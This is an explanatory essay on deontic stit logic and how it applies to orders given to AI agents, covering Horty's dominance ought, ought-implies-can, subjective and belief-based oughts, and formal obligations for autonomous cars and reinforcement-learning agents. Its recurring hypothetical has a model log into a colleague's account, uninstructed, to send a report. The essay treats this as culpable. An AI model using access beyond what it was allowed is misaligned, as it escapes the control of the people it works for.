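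Anthropic's constitution also generally holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. Uninstructed behaviour is behaviour that nobody explicitly requested and that rests on the model's own judgement. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. If α asks a model to get the report sent, without saying how, and the model logs in to γ's account to send it, α requested the sending but not the login. The login is therefore uninstructed, and the model cannot defend it by pointing to the order.

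OpenAI says that its chain of command covers underspecified instructions, especially when a model acts as an agent. It expects the model to fill in the details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

In stit logic, a side effect can be defined exactly as anything β's choice guarantees, apart from what α ordered, that was not already settled. Every realistic choice has side effects in this sense, since even filling in the form leaves a record at the help desk, so controlling side effects can't mean having none. Counting them would not help either, because one unauthorised login is worse than any number of routine records. The definition also leaves out side effects that β's choice risks but does not guarantee, and a careful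 agent has to control those as well.

Staying within bounds supplies part of what is missing, because it concerns what β is entitled to use. γ's account is out of bounds for β even if using it would do no damage. When the form is out of service, a model that stayed within bounds could ask γ to send the report, or tell α that it might be late. Either would be sensible, but the model would not have seen to it that the report was sent.

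## What the addressee must control and know

When the automatic form is out of service, nothing β is entitled to do will guarantee that the report is sent by noon. But α's order still seems to require something of β that it doesn't require of a colleague on holiday. To work out what, we need an account of obligation based on the choices available to β.

The simplest account reuses the ideal-history ought. β ought to see to it that Q when it ought to be that β sees to it that Q:

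O[β cstit: Q]

Horty associates this proposal with the philosophers Meinong and Chisholm, and it often works well. In an example from course notes at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Albert can do his best in a competition or coast. If he does his best, he either wins the medal (value 8) or performs well without winning (value 5). If he coasts, the value is 2. Albert wins on the ideal history, so it ought to be that he wins. But he can't guarantee a win, so it isn't true that he ought to see to it that he wins. He ought to see to it that he does his best, which seems the right thing to expect of him if his coach orders him to win.

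The proposal also covers cases where someone fails to do what she ought to do. Anne ought to fly to her aunt, and if she doesn't go, she ought to phone. Once she has missed her chance to fly, the best histories that remain are ones in which she phones.

### Keeping five dollars

Suppose β has $5 and can either keep it or bet it on a coin toss, ending up with $10 or nothing. If the value of a history is the money β ends up with, the only ideal history is the one in which β gambles and wins. Because β gambles in that history, the simple proposal implies that β ought to see to it that β gambles.

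This is Horty's gambling objection. Bartha (2002), reviewing Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds the objection completely convincing and adds that the conclusion follows whatever the odds. Even if the coin favoured β only once in a thousand tosses, β would still have to gamble.

That verdict is reasonable for some orders. If α says "Turn this $5 into $10", only the winning history conforms to the order, so β does have to gamble. The objection matters more for an order like "Do the best you can with this $5", or when an order names a result but α also cares about other things. Suppose β could run an untested script that will either send the report at once or wipe the archive. The script works on the best history, so the verdict is that β ought to run it, even if asking γ would probably get the report out a few minutes later.

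### Comparing choices

In *Agency and obligation*, Horty proposed a dominance ought, which compares β's choices instead of picking out the best history. Let K and K′ be two of β's choices at a moment, and let S be any combination of choices by all the other agents at that moment.

- K′ is *at least as good as* K if, for every S, value(h) ≤ value(h′) for every history h in K ∩ S and every history h′ in K′ ∩ S.
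- K′ *dominates* K if K′ is at least as good as K, but K is not at least as good as K′.
- ⊙[β cstit: Q], "β ought to see to it that Q", is true when Q holds on every history in every choice of β's that no other choice dominates.

(The last clause assumes that β has finitely many choices. Otherwise, roughly, every choice that fails to guarantee Q must have another that dominates it and does guarantee Q.)

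The gamble is at least as good as keeping the money only if its worst result is at least $5, but that result is $0. Keeping the money is at least as good as the gamble only if the gamble's best result is at most $5, but that result is $10. So neither choice dominates the other, and β is not obligated to gamble or to keep the money.

Another example from the course notes shows the role of S more clearly. A student can study or slack, while an administrator independently assigns a hard examiner or an easy one. Slacking with the easy examiner may turn out better than studying with the hard one, so studying doesn't come out ahead when all the histories are compared at once. But studying is better whichever examiner the student gets, so it dominates slacking.

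This reasoning by cases is safe only if the student's choice doesn't affect which case arises. Suppose the cases were passing and failing, with values of 4 and 0 for a student who studies and 6 and 2 for one who slacks. Slacking is then better in both cases. But if the chance of passing is 0.8 with studying and 0.1 without, studying has the higher expected value, 3.2 compared with 2.4. Horty's definition avoids this mistake because its cases are other agents' simultaneous choices, which are independent of β's.

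Suppose the report is worth 1 if it is sent and 0 if it isn't, and β can try a reliable mail server, try an unreliable one, or wait. Either server may fail, so β can't guarantee that the report is sent and has no obligation to see to it. But trying either server dominates waiting, because it can't turn out worse and may turn out better, so β ought to try one of them. This is a good account of what α's order can still require of β, except that it makes the servers equally acceptable even if one works 99 times in 100 and the other only once.

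Other people's choices can also limit what β ought to do. The notes describe two hosts, Rick and Morty, who can each invite A, invite B or do nothing. The party is worth 10 if they invite different people, 2 if they invite the same person, 1 if only one host invites anyone and 0 if neither does. As a pair, they ought to see to it that A and B are both invited, but each host ought only to invite one or the other. If both invite A, each has fulfilled his own obligation but the pair has failed. An order to a pair may therefore require something that the members' individual obligations don't ensure, unless they can talk first.

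Bartha objects that Horty gives each history the same value for every agent. If the bookmaker's money counts as much as β's, every outcome of the gamble is equally good and the example fails. Bartha would let the values vary from agent to agent. For an order, the natural ranking is usually α's, but the definition does not require it.

### Ten versions of "ought implies can"

If β ought to see to something in this sense, β has a choice that guarantees it. This is one version of the principle that ought implies can. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) distinguishes ten versions found in the philosophical literature and expresses each as a stit formula.

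In the table, ◇Q means that Q holds on at least one history through the moment, and [β] is short for Chellas stit. The last three columns apply each version to three orders. The first is the sergeant's order to remain subject to gravity. The second and third are orders to get the report sent. In the second, γ is at the next desk and free to send it too. In the third, the only server to send it from is unreliable.

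| Ought implies | If β ought to see to Q, then | Gravity | Report, γ free to send it | Report, unreliable server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | β has no obligation that ¬Q | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| actual possibility | ◇Q | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| ability | ◇[β]Q | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| violability | ◇¬Q | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| refrainability | ◇[β]¬[β]Q | excluded | allowed | allowed |
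| opportunity | ◇Q ∧ ◇¬Q | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| ability and opportunity | ◇[β]Q ∧ ◇¬Q | excluded | allowed | excluded |
| control | ◇[β]Q ∧ ◇[β]¬Q | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| normative possibility | it ought to be that ◇Q | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| normative ability | it ought to be that ◇[β]Q | allowed | allowed | excluded |

(The entries for the last two versions assume that the ideal histories run through the present moment. van Berkel and Lyon also consider logics in which they need not.)

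An order to do the inevitable thus violates five of the ten: violability, refrainability, opportunity, ability and opportunity, and control. It satisfies ability, because every choice guarantees what is already settled. The dominance ought ensures ability but not violability, so on Horty's definition the soldier ought to see to it that he remains subject to gravity.

van Berkel and Lyon avoid such results by defining a "deliberative" obligation, which holds only if the agent ought to see to Q and Q might fail. That makes "ought implies violability" true by definition, and they accept that the solution may look ad hoc. Karpov's formula for ordering, which puts deliberative stit after the ought, has a similar effect: it ensures both ability and opportunity.

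Ability and opportunity also seems the best of the ten for orders that name a result. Control is too strong, because it would release β from sending the report merely because γ might send it anyway. Refrainability is too weak on its own, because it allows an obligation to create an eclipse of the moon, which, as van Berkel and Lyon observe, nobody would find difficult to violate. If only the unreliable server is available, ability and opportunity excludes an obligation to get the report sent, but it allows an obligation to try the server.

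The other half of the principle, that β could have failed, is also ambiguous. Belnap and Perloff (1992), in *The way of the agent*, find that whether "if an agent did something, then the agent could have done otherwise" is true depends on what "otherwise" refers to and on the difference between "could" and "might". If β sends the report while γ, at the next desk, could also send it, β could have refrained from sending it but could not have ensured that it stayed unsent.

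None of these formulas represents knowledge. A clerk who doesn't know the combination of a safe can still open it in the sense of ◇[β]Q, because one of the sequences the clerk could dial is the right one. "Open the safe" would then count as an ordinary order that the clerk can carry out.

### A coin that has already landed

Horty devised three puzzles to show what goes wrong when a theory of obligation leaves out what the agent knows. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) sets them out with a hidden coin. γ places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from β. β can then bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in whether β gets 5, 10 or 0 for not betting.

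In the first puzzle, not betting pays 5, as keeping the money did in the original gamble, but the coin has already landed when β chooses. If it is heads up, betting on heads is certain to pay 10, so it dominates the other choices. If it is tails up, the same is true of betting on tails. Either way β ought to bet, and β can work this out without looking at the coin. So under the dominance ought, β has no obligation to gamble when the coin is still to be tossed, but does have one when it has landed out of sight.

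In the second puzzle, not betting pays 10, so β should obviously not bet. But if the coin is heads up, betting on heads also pays 10, so neither choice dominates the other. Judged by dominance, then, β has no obligation to refrain from betting.

In the third, not betting pays nothing, and β ought to win. β knows this too, but knowing it doesn't help β choose a bet, so although β can win, β can't knowingly do so.

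Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call the dominance ought *objective* and add a *subjective* ought. They use KQ for "β knows that Q", which is true when Q holds in every situation β can't distinguish from the actual one. β always knows which bet β is making, but not which way up the coin is. To find what β subjectively ought to do, we compare the results of each choice at every moment where, for all β knows, β might be. One choice is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at all of those moments. β subjectively ought to see to whatever every undominated choice would bring about at all of those moments.

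Betting on heads pays 10 if the coin is heads up and 0 if it is tails up, and betting on tails pays the reverse. In the first puzzle, not betting pays 5 either way. No choice dominates another, so β has no subjective obligation to bet. In the second puzzle, not betting pays 10 either way and dominates both bets, so β subjectively ought not to bet.

In the third puzzle, β has no subjective obligation to win, because each bet might lose. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three choices as undominated, but by their definition both bets dominate not betting, since a bet pays nothing at worst and may pay 10. So β subjectively ought to bet, which seems right and doesn't affect their conclusion about winning.

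Two principles hold for the subjective ought:

⊙ₛ[β]Q → ◇KQ

⊙ₛ[β]Q → K□⊙ₛ[β]Q

If β subjectively ought to see to Q, β can do so knowingly, and β knows that the obligation is settled. The third puzzle shows that the objective ought doesn't satisfy the first principle. Horty's own solution gets virtually the same results by counting a bet on heads as the same type of action whichever way up the coin is, but Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic is easier to axiomatise.

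### What β believes

The subjective ought often fails to require an act when it should. In the well-known Miners' Puzzle, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and a flood is coming. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. Most people think that rescuers who have no idea which shaft the miners are in ought to block neither. The subjective ought doesn't require this, because blocking neither doesn't dominate blocking A, which would save one more miner if they are in A.

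Using probabilities gives a better answer. If each shaft is equally likely to hold the miners, blocking one saves five of them on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, applies a similar logic to the Miners' Puzzle. It isn't a stit logic, but it also derives obligations from expected value and allows for incomplete information.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a belief-based ought to stit logic. In this sense, β ought to see to it that something holds if every choice that maximises expected value, according to β's own probabilities, brings it about.

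Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist reads on a chart that a patient has an empty stomach. The chart is wrong, and the anaesthetic kills the patient. Giving it to a patient with an empty stomach has a value of 1, giving it to one who has eaten has a value of −1, and withholding it has a value of 0. If p is the probability the anaesthetist gives to an empty stomach, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic is

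p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is greater than 0 whenever p is above one half. With the chart in hand, she ought in the belief-based sense to give it. Objectively she ought to withhold it. Subjectively she has neither obligation, because she can't rule out either possibility and neither choice dominates. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen conclude that her belief, together with her ignorance of the meal, gives a good reason to excuse her.

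The next table applies the three oughts to the coin puzzles, with heads and tails equally likely in β's opinion.

| Payoff for not betting | Objective ought | Subjective ought | Belief-based ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | bet and win | no obligation to bet or not to | no obligation to bet or not to |
| 10 | no obligation to bet or not to | do not bet | do not bet |
| 0 | bet and win | bet | bet |

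In the first row, a bet has an expected value of 5, the same as not betting. If β thought heads even slightly more likely than tails, β would have a belief-based obligation to bet on heads. The obligation to gamble returns whenever the odds are slightly better than even. An α who prefers a certain 5 to a risky 10 has to build that preference into the values.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose that not betting pays nothing and α orders β to win. β guesses heads, and the coin is heads up.

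On the objective ought, β's lucky guess satisfies the order. β ought to win and does. β also saw to it that β won, in the sense of deliberative stit, because betting on heads guaranteed the win and β could have lost by betting on tails.

On the subjective ought, the order can require only that β bet. The lucky guess satisfies that requirement, but a losing guess would too. On the belief-based ought, the result depends on β's opinion about the coin. If β thought the chances were even, either bet satisfies the obligation. If β thought tails more likely, β ought to have bet on tails and violated the obligation by betting on heads, even though that bet won.

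The result for the subjective ought is different if β could have been certain of winning. Suppose β can also press a button that detects which way up the coin is and places the right bet. Pressing it pays 10 either way and dominates every other choice, so β now has a subjective obligation to win. The logic also contains the principle

⊙ₛ[β]Q → ⊙ₛ[β]KQ

which means that β ought to win knowingly. If β ignores the button and guesses correctly, β has won, but not knowingly. The lucky guess has satisfied one obligation and violated the other.

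Similarly, a manager might order a clerk to open a safe, and the clerk might dial the right numbers by chance without looking at the written combination in the drawer. The safe is open, as the manager ordered, but the manager would be unwise to rely on the clerk next time. The objective ought is the better test of whether β did what α ordered. If β does everything possible to win but guesses wrongly, β hasn't won as ordered. The other two oughts better explain why α still has no complaint.

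When the button is available, β's belief-based obligation to win oddly disappears as soon as β feels sure of winning. If β isn't certain which way up the coin is, pressing the button has the highest expected value, so β ought to win. If β becomes certain that it is heads up, betting on heads has the same expected value. But β can be certain without knowing, so the definition still covers the possibility that the coin is tails up, in which case betting on heads would lose, and β is no longer obliged to win.

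### Obligations for machines

Most of this logic was written for people, but in 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello implemented Horty's logic of ought on a computer. According to Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, the three devised a calculus for the logic, which Yuko Murakami had axiomatised, and used Athena, an interactive theorem prover, to show that a machine could carry out the reasoning. Their aim was a robot whose ethical conclusions someone could check as proofs.

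An interactive prover needs a person to guide it. Lyon's *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) later gave the first algorithms that search for proofs in deontic stit logics automatically. If a formula has no proof, the algorithms construct a counterexample.

A proof shows what follows from a set of obligations, whatever system has them. Engineers usually want to know whether a specific system has a certain obligation, a problem called model checking. They need a model that lists the system's possible states, its choices and the values of the outcomes. For a single moment with finitely many choices, Horty's definition suggests discarding every choice that another dominates, then checking whether Q holds on every history in the remaining choices.

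Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars. Designers of autonomous systems generally use temporal logics, which describe what happens over time but, Shea-Blymyer argues, are unsuitable on their own for reasoning about obligations. In stit notation, a rule against reckless lane changes could take the form

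⊙[car cstit: G ¬(the car changes lanes recklessly)]

where G means "always from now on". With temporal logic alone, a designer can write that the car never changes lanes recklessly, but not that it ought not to. The analysis showed that the logic could express well-posed rules from Intel's proposal, and also that some of them had undesirable consequences.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) extended this work by examining how obligations carry over from one time to another, and by presenting and demonstrating algorithms that determine whether a system has an obligation. It left open how to adjust the values so that a system acquires a given obligation, and how a group's obligations affect those of its members. Rick and Morty have the second problem with their invitations.

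Dominance is a poor guide for a machine that must act on probabilities, as the example of the two mail servers showed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore propose a logic based on expected value. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and its policy is the rule it then uses to choose actions. One of their two algorithms checks whether an agent has the right strategic obligations, which concern a whole course of action instead of a single choice. The other changes an existing policy so that it meets obligations written in the logic.

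They argue that working with logical formulas makes the trade-offs more transparent than adjusting the rewards does. They illustrate the algorithms on toy gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares, and on simplified models of neural network policies. These examples demonstrate the method but don't provide evidence about cars on a road.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build the obligation into learning. The agent has a mission, such as getting quickly from one place to another, and a deontic formula D that prohibits certain ways of carrying it out. The problem is to

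maximise U(π) subject to π satisfying D

where π is the policy and U(π) measures how well it performs the mission. This resembles an order to get the report sent combined with a ban on using γ's account. Their method improves the policy step by step and provably reaches a constrained local maximum. A very different policy that also satisfies D might perform the mission better.

In these logics, obligations come from the values of outcomes. A model checker can therefore confirm that a car ought to keep its distance according to the values its designers chose, but not that those values are right. The car can also have an obligation and fail to fulfil it, so a designer has to check the policy against the obligation too. The model doesn't represent α's order separately, so if α changes the order, someone has to change the values or the formula to match.

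Other recent work extends the logic. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines obligation and agency with time that advances in separate steps. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) takes a deontic logic encoded in a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs, and adds a stit operator and obligations for particular agents. In that encoding, whatever an agent sees to is true, and nothing impossible is obligatory.

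A gridworld has a short list of states and moves, and its designer can give every outcome a value. Nobody has such a list for the language model that has to get the report sent, because it can write to any colleague, run any script and word a request in any number of ways. Before using these methods to check the model's obligations, someone would have to decide which of those differences count as different choices.
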